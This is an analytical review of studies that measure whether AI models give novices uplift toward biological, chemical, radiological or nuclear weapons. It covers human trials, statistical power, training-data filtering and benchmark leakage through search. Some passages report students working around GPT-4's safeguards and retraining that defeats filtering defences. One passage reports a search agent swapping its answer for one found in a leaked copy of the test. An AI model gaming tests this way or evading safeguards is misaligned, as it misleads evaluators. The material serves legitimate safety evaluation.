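In the long-form virology exercise, novices with only the internet scored 58.2% and those with models scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues treat the scores as statistically similar. Everyone received the main published paper on the method and had two hours to study it before starting the exercise's six parts.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving participants the paper removed most of the models' advantage because they only had to interpret the literature, not find it. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, gives the same explanation in its summary. If this is right, much of the uplift on other tasks comes from finding the right source, and an attacker who already has that source would gain much less.

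Some of the evidence is consistent with this explanation. When the researchers tested models alone on the exercise, with web access but without the paper, the models consistently found the appropriate literature, so they could have found it for a novice if the researchers had not supplied it. One participant who worked without a model also wrote that AI seemed less necessary for this exercise than for tasks that required a lot of searching.

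But several other things could have produced the same result:

- **Too few people.** The researchers list 15 participants for the exercise. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin on the difference between two groups of seven and eight is about 20 points. A real uplift of 10 points could easily go unnoticed.
- **Refusals.** Two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the requests. Participants may have met similar refusals, which would have reduced the help they got whether or not they had the paper.
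- **Differences between the parts.** People with models did significantly better on the fourth part, while those without did better on the second, third and fifth. A single explanation for the overall score may not fit all of these.

The researchers also report that they accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for participants. Three of the ten marking criteria for the final part covered that section, so they marked people on the other seven. This makes the comparison between people and models working alone unreliable. The omission is unlikely to explain why the two groups of people scored alike, since both received the same instructions.

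The explanation also fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from participants' notes, that correcting major errors may explain the models' benefit better than gathering information does. If so, the benefit should have persisted when everyone had the paper. That conclusion is itself uncertain, because the estimated effect on error correction ranges from about 6 to 67 percentage points.

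A direct test would divide people into four groups and give them the paper, models, both, or neither. If the authors are right, models would provide a large uplift to people without the paper and little or none to people with it. Their interpretation is plausible, but it will remain unproven until someone runs this test.

### Objections to the design

The written-test results come from only ten people, although Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies for extremely small samples of 8 to 10 participants. But each person answered roughly 40 questions and worked in both conditions, which yields far more data than one attempt per person would. This is enough to show that these ten people benefited, but it is weaker evidence of how much other novices would.

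Alternating between conditions can also make the uplift look smaller. People can apply what they learn from a model on one question to the next, when they have only the internet, and this would raise the internet-only scores.

Pay is a more serious concern. Participants earned $28 an hour on the written tests and $50 on the coding tasks. The researchers count the lack of bonuses on the written tests as a safeguard against cheating, but it also gave participants less reason to persist with a difficult search. Low effort probably lowers scores more without a model than with one, because someone who just pastes a question into a chatbot may still get a good answer.

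The researchers also could not hide from participants which condition they were in, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people who know they lack AI may become discouraged and try less hard, which inflates the apparent effect of AI. They may also try harder to compensate, which reduces it. Discouragement seems quite possible here, since after each task the form asked people without AI which obstacles they thought a model might have helped them overcome.

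Low effort may well have inflated the uplift, but it's hard to see how it could have produced most of it. For low effort to explain the whole uplift on VCT, the same novices would have to have been capable of scoring 27.7% with the internet alone, when experts who could search scored 22.2%. On the human-pathogen test, they would have to have been capable of 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts.

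The researchers also guarded against their own bias. The people who collected the data couldn't see the answer keys, except those of the two public tests, and didn't learn the results until the end. Exact-match questions also leave little room for a marker's expectations to affect the score.

Participants found some of the questions online, which is a problem mainly for the two public tests, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench. The largest gains on written questions came from tests whose makers hadn't released the answers. People in both conditions could also look up any posted answers, which would tend to narrow the gap between the two groups rather than create one.

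*Novice Uplift?* goes too far in arguing that most of the tasks were too harmless to reveal much about weapons, and that only the long-form exercise truly tested dual-use knowledge. VCT covers practical work on viruses, and the screening task in ABC-Bench is sensitive enough that three recent models refused it on every attempt when Liu and colleagues tested them.

The objection is stronger against the paper's claim about safeguards. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting dual-use information from the models. In the body of the paper, the figure is the share whose written comments gave no sign of such difficulty, as classified by a language model. People who never asked for anything a model would refuse also fall into that group. The classification may be unreliable too, since it recorded model refusals for 22% of participants in the internet-only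 condition, who weren't supposed to be using a model.

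## Trials on planning and laboratory tasks

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices gained most from AI models on set questions and coding tasks, and gained nothing measurable on the long virology exercise. Someone trying to cause harm would face work more like that exercise. They would have to plan over days or weeks, decide what to ask, and eventually do hands-on work. Several groups have tested people on such tasks, usually with a control group that had internet access. The trials published in 2024 found little or no uplift. Later trials of written planning have found more, at least for some models and some types of weapon, but the largest laboratory trial found no significant gain in its main outcome.

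### Written planning in 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which 45 people played attackers in 15 teams of three. Their experience of biology and language models varied. The researchers randomly gave each team either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and judges scored the feasibility of each written plan.

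Teams with a model did not score significantly higher than teams without one. According to AI CERTs, a certification company that summarised the study, teams had up to 80 hours, the judges used a nine-point scale, and the teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

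A difference this small is no evidence that models made the plans worse, but 15 plans are also too few to show that models didn't help. If five teams had only the internet and ten had a model, the models would have had to improve the average plan by at least 1.5 standard deviations for an 80% chance of a significant result. That improvement would move an average plan into the top 7%.

OpenAI published a larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), in the same month. Fifty biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students with at least one university biology course each completed five written tasks. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Outside experts, who didn't know which participants had used the model, scored the answers from 1 to 10.

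| Measure | Average gain for biologists | Average gain for students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | +0.82 | +0.41 |

GPT-4 didn't save either group any time, and each task took about 20 to 30 minutes.

None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Testing many differences is likely to produce a few "significant" ones by chance, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With five measures, five tasks and two groups, there are 50 possible tests. If OpenAI corrected for all of them, a difference had to be so large that chance would produce it only once in 1,000 times. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. That would be good evidence of uplift if OpenAI had named total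 accuracy as its main outcome before seeing the data, but is otherwise only suggestive.

The students' smaller gain may be due more to refusals than to their lack of training. The biologists used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent time trying to get around its safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the biologists'. Neither version could browse the web. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

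OpenAI concluded that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. This supports the argument from public sources, at least for people with some training in biology. It is also a reason the uplift might have been small, rather than just hard to detect.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the RAND and OpenAI studies were too limited to be conclusive. In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence and reported that all three studies with an internet comparison (RAND's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's test of Claude 3) had found a non-significant increase in risk. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" but had not given enough detail for the reviewers to tell whether it was significant.

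Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out an attack. The three studies don't support a conclusion that strong. RAND's study could have detected only an enormous effect, OpenAI acknowledged that its own could detect only very large ones, and Anthropic's reported some uplift. The review did establish that nobody had yet demonstrated a clear uplift over the internet.

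### Planning trials since 2025

Two developers have since reported that access to their models clearly improved written plans compared with internet access alone. One of them, Anthropic, says participants in its trials had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the 2025 trial of the Claude 4 models had groups of 8 to 10 people and that graders from the consulting firm Deloitte used a detailed rubric.

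The website AI for Less Suffering quotes Anthropic's finding that people with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, "received much higher scores" than the internet-only group. Their plans also had substantially fewer critical failures, which are errors serious enough to make a plan fail. About a year earlier, Anthropic had reported only minor uplift for Claude 3.

*RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a later virology trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for "agentic Mythos Preview". If the second score is for people working with the model, the uplift was 41 points on a 100-point scale. But the label could also mean that the model worked by itself, in which case the gap wouldn't be uplift as the formula defines it.

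The same summary reports an average of 4.3 critical failures for people assisted by Mythos Preview and 6.6 for those assisted by Claude Opus 4.6. That is a large improvement, but a plan with four critical failures presumably still doesn't work. A novice could gain 41 points and remain unable to produce a workable plan, although someone able to find and fix the last four errors would be much closer to one.

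With groups of 8 to 10, the margin of error on such a gap is probably about 20 points, much as for Zhang and colleagues' long virology exercise. A 41-point gap is therefore unlikely to be due to luck, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 points. Anthropic tests its own models, but this is less of a worry here than it would be for a finding of no uplift, because a large uplift obliges the company to add costly safeguards, although it also advertises how capable the model is.

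The other developer is Amazon. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked there, recruited 527 non-experts to write plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For every domain except nuclear, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- a crossover group, which planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with a pre-release AI model on the second;
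- a control group, which planned with a search engine for one day;
- a treatment group, which planned with the model from the start, also for one day.

Gupta and colleagues use the term generative uplift for the model's help in writing a plan from scratch. They measure it by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the first-day plans made without the model. Revisionist uplift is the model's help in improving an existing plan, measured by comparing the crossover group's two versions. Four to six experts assessed each plan without knowing which plans had involved the model.

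Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if at least one measure rose significantly, after correction for multiple comparisons, and by at least 10% of its range. The measure had to meet these conditions in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. Separately, experts rated whether the model's instructions were as good as those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate in the field.

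| Domain | Share of model-assisted work with expert-level instructions | Material uplift over a search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological rows show why the baseline matters. The model's instructions were about equally good in both domains, but people with the model did materially better than people with a search engine only in the radiological one. A tester who had looked only at the model's output would have rated the two risks alike. The ratings can't explain the difference. A search engine may have helped the chemical planners nearly as much as the model did, or the planners may have failed to turn good instructions into better plans.

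The finding of "no material uplift" is compatible with some help from the model. In the chemical domain, the practical side of the plans, as opposed to the science, improved on revision and came close to the threshold. In biology, the study compared about 49 plans written with the model from the start with about 90 written without it. Samples of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, before the correction for multiple comparisons, which makes detection harder. The test is far more sensitive than RAND's, but it could still have missed a small uplift.

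The revisionist comparison can't separate the model's help from the benefit of more time. The crossover group had access to the model on the second day, but people usually improve a plan when they return to it, and no group spent a second day revising with only a search engine. Requiring generative uplift as well reduces the risk of a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues also report that in at least one domain the two comparisons gave significant results in opposite directions, so a trial that measured only one of them could have been misleading.

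After finding the radiological uplift, Amazon trained the model not to give the specific kinds of help involved and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the altered model no longer exceeded their thresholds. The uplift finding therefore applies to the model before those changes, not to what the public can get from it.

In its trial of Beam, Reflection AI instead compared the model with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Twenty people without a scientific education, ten per model, had five hours to write a plan using only their assigned model. The Beam users averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi users 6.6, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without that person the Kimi average would have been 1.1.

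Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial had no internet-only group, so it couldn't measure uplift over the internet. It does set a rough limit, because if nobody can score below zero, Beam used alone can't have beaten the internet by more than 0.4 points on average in this sample. A real user would also have a search engine and might do better with both.

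The average also obscures one participant's score of 56, which matters if one capable person is enough to do harm. Ten people are too few to show whether that participant was unusually skilled, lucky or helped a lot by Kimi K3.

Nearly all of these planning scores depend on the judgement of a few specialists. Peppin and colleagues point out that one consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in the RAND, OpenAI and Claude 3 studies. Deloitte, which graded the Claude 4 trial, bought Gryphon in 2024. Another firm, Nemesys Insights, supplied co-authors for the Amazon study and built Reflection AI's rubric. Nobody can check these judgements by carrying out the plans, so if the specialists overrate polished writing, for example, the same bias could affect several trials. OpenAI noticed that people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers, but it couldn't tell whether they knew more or had only written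 more down.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Laboratory results are easier to check, since cells either grow or die. They also depend on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong, which a written plan doesn't test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which Hong and colleagues ran at Active Site, a research nonprofit, in the summer of 2025.

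The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods, materials and equipment to use. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from decided whether it met the standard.

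The researchers chose three of the five tasks as the core because together they represent the main steps in producing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and making a virus that can't reproduce by itself. Before the trial began, they registered completion of all three as the main outcome. The table combines the researchers' figures with those in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary.

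| Task | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Making the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

In the last row, five of 76 people succeeded without AI and four of 77 succeeded with it. One more success with AI and one fewer without would have reversed the order, so the AI group's lower figure is not evidence that AI hindered people.

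The best evidence of uplift comes from the cell-growing task. People with AI succeeded more often, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). They also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025). This comparison is slightly less reliable because the people who dropped out of one group may differ from those who dropped out of the other.

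Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. The steps are not independent evidence, because the same people attempted them in sequence and anyone who failed an early step couldn't complete the later ones. A few more able people in the AI group could have produced a lead at nearly every step. The researchers' statistical model of progress through each task gave a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped, depending on the task. This is suggestive, but well short of the near-certainty that leads at 21 of 22 independent steps would provide.

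These gains are much smaller than the ones on benchmark questions, where Zhang and colleagues' novices multiplied their VCT score by more than five with models of about the same age. Several of Hong and colleagues' observations help to explain the gap:

- Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it.
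- For assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.
- Participants who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.
- Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

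Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions, which experts write in technical language, make a model look more useful than it is to someone who doesn't know what to ask. They add that their own trial may underestimate what more skilled users of AI could achieve. Both could be true, and the trial can't show how much each contributes.

### A pilot study with ChatGPT o1

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. The task, which takes about three days, was to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

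If o1 made no difference, a lead at least that large would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. With five people per group and only one success in the control group, the result would have been significant only if all five people with o1 had succeeded. After second attempts, the paper reports totals of four out of five with o1 and three out of five without. The control total doesn't match the paper's text, which describes only one additional success in that group, for a total of two.

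Experts also gave hints to participants who got stuck, so the later results partly reflect human help. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a test of method and don't claim to have measured uplift. Some of their most useful findings are about how people used the models. An earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model didn't have this problem, but reading its long answers slowed people down.

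Romero-Severson and colleagues also thought their task was too easy for people with only the internet, which left AI little room to improve the result. The core tasks in the Active Site trial were too hard, and so few people in either group completed them that a real difference would have been hard to see.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

A significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce. A non-significant result may mean there is no effect, or that the trial was too small to detect one. Which is more likely depends on the trial's power, the probability of a significant result if there is a real effect of a given size.

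For success rates, a standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a rise from 5% to 20%, the formula gives 73 participants per group, and a slightly more precise version gives about 75. Detecting a smaller gain requires far larger groups.

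| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 33 |
| 5% | 20% | 73 |
| 5% | 15% | 138 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |

The Active Site trial, with 76 and 77 people in its groups, could be expected to detect a fourfold increase from 5%, but not a doubling. Hong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion starting from the 6.6% they observed. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12% and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%.

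The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40.4% with AI. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were harder than both groups expected, so the trial lost most of its statistical power.

The trial is still informative, but what it rules out depends on whether one looks at the difference or the ratio between the two groups' success rates. The difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% interval roughly −10 to +7), which excludes the 15-point gain the forecasters expected. The ratio was 0.79, with an interval (0.24 to 2.62) that includes the forecasters' ratio of 2.25 (27% to 12%). The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of novices to complete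 the core tasks in eight weeks, but it provides little evidence about whether they doubled a very small share.

Hong and colleagues built a statistical model that combines all five tasks. It accounts for differences in task difficulty and in people's ability, and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. The model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical laboratory task of this kind by 1.42, which would raise a 20% success rate to about 28%. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true multiple is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% probability that AI helps at all.

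This is the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers chose the method afterward, so it deserves less confidence than one from a planned analysis. Multiplying it across tasks would also be a mistake. Three gains of 1.42 in a row would nearly triple the overall success rate, but the same model's estimate for the whole core sequence is a gain of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The clearest gain was in growing cells, which more than half of the internet-only group could already do, rather than in the steps where most people failed.

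Researchers disagree about what to do when large enough trials are impractical. OpenAI argued in its 2024 study that the usual significance tests guard mainly against false alarms, whereas in this field missing a real danger may be much worse. Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and recommend abandoning formal significance testing in laboratory uplift studies in favour of detailed records of where people succeed and fail. Such records are valuable, but without a fair comparison between groups they can't show that AI made the difference. Reporting the full interval, as Hong and colleagues did, avoids most of the problem, because readers can see that 1.42 is the best estimate and that values as low as 0.74 or as high as 2.62 remain possible.

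### Objections to the laboratory trial

The most common objection is that the models are out of date. Participants started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got GPT-5 only in August, with about two weeks left. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They recorded that participants' models often got DNA sequences wrong, but this obstacle seems to have shrunk. When Reflection AI gave ABC-Bench's DNA fragment task to 13 open-weight models in 2026, three succeeded on every completed attempt.

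The 2025 models already outscored expert virologists on VCT, but this advantage didn't carry over to laboratory work. If people failed because they lacked hands-on practice or didn't know what to ask, a more knowledgeable model would be of limited help. Laboratory uplift therefore can't safely be inferred from newer models' higher scores, but this doesn't show that the uplift is still small. Finding out would require repeating the trial, which Active Site says it intends to do.

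Critics can also object to the restricted internet access. Both groups could read forums but not post on them, and they couldn't use email or messaging apps. A real novice could describe a failed experiment online and ask what went wrong, which is much the same help a chatbot gives. Blocking this probably lowered the internet-only scores and made AI look more useful by comparison, so the restriction can't explain why the trial found so little uplift. The restriction is also fairly realistic for someone afraid of attracting attention.

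Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, which seems to mean staying to the end rather than succeeding at the tasks. An attacker who cared about the outcome might work harder, practise at home and keep going after repeated failures. But participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, and the two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration. Weak motivation would probably have lowered success in both groups, and it could have hidden some uplift by keeping nearly everyone from finishing. There is no way to tell how much uplift was hidden, if any.

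The trial also tested only novices, so it didn't directly measure the effect on people with laboratory training, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. OpenAI's biologists gained more from GPT-4 than its students did, although only the biologists had the version that didn't refuse. Half of the participants in the Active Site trial were studying biology-related subjects, so "novice" was a fairly broad category there too. Testing novices makes sense for thresholds like OpenAI's "High" level, which concern them, but a small uplift for this group would be compatible with a larger one for a graduate student.

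Finally, the researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and treated the tasks as separate exercises. A person acting alone would have to obtain everything and make the steps work together. AI might help with those stages, and the trial would not have measured that help. Many people would also fail at those stages with or without AI, so the 5% to 7% completion rate on the core tasks overstates how many could manage the whole process alone.

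## Models tested with and without search

Testers usually test models on hazardous knowledge without web search (closed-book), but many people now use models that search the web before answering. A closed-book score depends only on what the model knows and can work out from that knowledge. With search, the score also depends on whether the model finds a useful source and draws the right conclusion from it. A single percentage can't show how much each of these contributed.

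In the earlier example of sticky rye bread, a model may recall the cause from training. It may also look up the brand of flour and find a data sheet listing a low falling number, but it then has to work out what that number means for this loaf. The table shows which of these abilities each test-taker can use.

| Test-taker | Stored knowledge | Retrieval | Reasoning over sources |
|---|---|---|---|
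| Model, closed-book | Yes | No | No |
| Model given the right passage | Yes | No, the tester has done it | Yes |
| Model with search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Novice with a search engine | Little in this field | Yes | Limited by lack of training |

A novice with a search engine can look things up but lacks most of the knowledge a model has stored, which also makes it harder to search and to interpret the results. When the model can search too, its lead over the novice has to come from what it already knows, how well it searches and how well it uses what it finds.

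### Filtering knowledge out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* studies stored knowledge by preventing some models from acquiring it. Researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same design and amount of training, but filtered hazardous biology out of the training text for some of them. The unfiltered models provide a comparison that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lacks.

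The filter used a list of about 6,000 specialist terms. The "strong" version removed every document containing two or more of them, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The "weak" version did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier screened the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

All the scores below are closed-book, and guessing would earn 25% in every row.

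| WMDP biology questions | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| 868 questions that are harder to guess from the options | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| 1,076 questions, with the model rating each answer separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |

On the full test, the filtered models seem to have kept a fair amount of knowledge. Much of this apparent knowledge disappears when the questions are harder to answer correctly without it. The researchers removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. In the last row, the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models score about the same as guessing. Filtering did little damage to performance on four general tests, where the average was 56.1% for the unfiltered model, 57.9% with the weak filter and 55.5% with the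 strong one.

The researchers then tested whether the filtered models could use information they hadn't stored. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 four-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and gave each model the questions with and without the relevant abstract. According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. EleutherAI suggests that a small gap remained because the best answers draw on both stored knowledge and the supplied text.

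EleutherAI compares the open-book condition to a search that always works. The models didn't have to choose search terms, reject a misleading page or detect that a page lacked the answer. Real searches would probably have helped them less. The filter may have made them worse at searching, since it removed the documents containing the specialist vocabulary a good search needs. But these were small models with no separate training in following instructions, and current models are likely to read sources much better.

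It is also unclear how much reasoning the questions required. The paper describes them as trivial for non-experts who have the abstract, but Claude was prompted to write questions that required deep understanding and solid background knowledge. The result shows only that the filtered models had basic reading comprehension if the questions were trivial, but if they were hard, it shows that knowledge of ordinary biology, which the filter mostly left alone, was enough to understand hazardous material.

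The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which retrains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes a chosen subject. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did badly even when given the abstract. So filtering removed the stored knowledge, and circuit breaking interfered with the use of supplied knowledge. But when the researchers retrained the models on relevant papers and then supplied the abstracts, none of the defences worked.

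### Whether search puts filtered knowledge back within reach

If dangerous information is on the web, a model that can search may be able to find it, even if the model has stored little of it. A score near chance without search would then show only that the model has to look the information up. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges this limitation for information that is easy to find, and recommends filtering training data as one of several layers of defence.

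Filtering dangerous material out of training data can still help when refusal training or monitoring fails. Some critics argue that filtering is redundant because developers need one of those measures anyway to keep a model from using dangerous material it finds online, and if the measure works, it will also stop the model from giving dangerous answers from memory. But no safeguard works perfectly, and users of an open-weight model can escape monitoring and undo refusal training. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models still trailed the unfiltered one on WMDP after retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers.

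This supports filtering as a defence against retraining, but it doesn't address search, because anyone who downloads a model can also connect it to a search tool. *Deep Ignorance* argues in a footnote to its August 2025 preprint that a model used this way would probably offer limited uplift, since people could use the same search tool without it. In the uplift formula, the search tool is already part of the baseline, *B*, so a filtered model could add only its general knowledge and its skill at searching and reading.

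The footnote's argument is convincing for a fact that one obvious search would turn up. For harder material, it depends on a search tool being about as useful to a novice as to a model. All the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study could search the internet, but those without models got very few VCT questions right.

However, the models in that trial had not been filtered this way, so the trial can't show how much of the uplift on VCT came from stored knowledge and how much from better searching and reading. To separate the two, researchers could give one group of novices a filtered model with search, another an unfiltered model with search, and a third only the internet. The filtered group's lead over the internet-only group would be the uplift that remains after filtering.

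### Test answers that leak through search

A model that can search may also find the test itself, as a few of Zhang and colleagues' participants did. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often three search agents from Perplexity, an AI search company, did this. They counted a question as leaked if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets.

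The three benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, which is a set of short factual questions. None was a hazardous-knowledge test. The last column of the table compares scores with and without search for Sonar Deep Research, the agent that gained most from searching.

| Benchmark | Questions for which an agent retrieved a copy | Effect of search on Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
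| Humanity's Last Exam | about 3.4% | Score roughly tripled |
| SimpleQA | 1.0% to 1.2% | Score more than doubled |
| GPQA | 1.9% to 4.2% | Almost no change |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Deep Research scored about 20 points higher on leaked questions than on the rest. In one logged case, it replaced its own wrong answer with the one in the leaked copy. The gap could also have arisen because the leaked questions were easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran those questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%.

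On GPQA, the agents did no better on leaked questions than on the others. But Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the leaked questions fell when they were rerun with Hugging Face blocked, an effect that the simpler comparison had hidden.

The effect on a whole benchmark is small. If the 15% means percentage points, losing 15 points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the total score by about half a point. That could change the ranking of models with close scores, but it is too small to explain a score that tripled. Most of the gain from search came from pages outside Hugging Face.

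Some of those other pages may have contained leaked answers too. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when Han and colleagues limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release. The newer pages could have included copies of the questions, discussions of them, or just useful new information. The check caught only Hugging Face copies with the benchmark's name in the web address, so the 3.4% is best read as a minimum. It also applies only to Perplexity's agents. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read its dataset previews.

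Han and colleagues conclude that the models could answer most GPQA questions without going online. A model's score with search can therefore come almost entirely from stored knowledge and reasoning. Skilled non-experts did badly on GPQA even with full web access, so very little of a model's lead over a person with a browser on this test comes from the model's own searching.

WMDP is open to the same kind of leak because its questions and answers are public. A model that found the answer key would score higher without being any more dangerous. Private tests are much safer, though Han and colleagues warn that questions can also leak through published logs of an agent's searches. They recommend blocking known sources of copies, checking the logs for exact matches with test questions, and reporting both steps along with the score.

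### Reporting scores against a stated access condition

Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, proposes reporting each change in a benchmark score against a declared reference condition:

Δ*Z* = *Z* − *Z*⁽ʳ⁾

*Z* is the set of scores under the condition being tested, and *Z*⁽ʳ⁾ is the corresponding set under the reference condition *r*. Mahato keeps the scores separate instead of averaging them, because a system might improve on ordinary biology questions while giving more correct answers to hazardous ones.

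One of Mahato's experiments shows why the baseline matters. Claude Opus 4.5 with either of two added safety filters passed a test of whether it intervened more often on sensitive requests than on matched harmless ones. But Opus alone already had a gap of 55.3 percentage points between the two kinds of request. One filter added nothing to the gap, and the other reduced it by 4.3 points. Someone who saw only the final answers would have wrongly credited the filters.

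Mahato calls such changes "uplift", but they are changes in a system's benchmark results, not gains in what a person can do. The access conditions in this preprint concern safeguards rather than the internet. The same method would work for search, with three scores for each model:

- *C*, the closed-book score;
- *P*, the score when the tester supplies the right passage;
- *R*, the score with live search.

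*R* − *C* is how much search raises the score, and *P* − *R* is how much the score drops when the model has to find the passage itself. *Deep Ignorance* compared *C* with *P* for its filtered models but didn't measure *R*. Han and colleagues compared *C* with *R* but didn't measure *P*. Neither experiment measured all three, so neither shows how much of the difficulty lies in finding the information and how much in using it.

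### An item-by-item search test

Comparing a model's total score with a searcher's total doesn't show whether they got the same questions right. Testers could find out by checking each item separately:

1. Remove the answer options, for both the searchers and the model.
2. Fix a search budget, such as 30 minutes and 20 queries per item, with AI summaries turned off and known copies of the test blocked.
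3. Record whether the searchers find a passage that supports the correct answer.
4. Score the model closed-book, and report its results separately for the items where searchers found a passage and those where they didn't.

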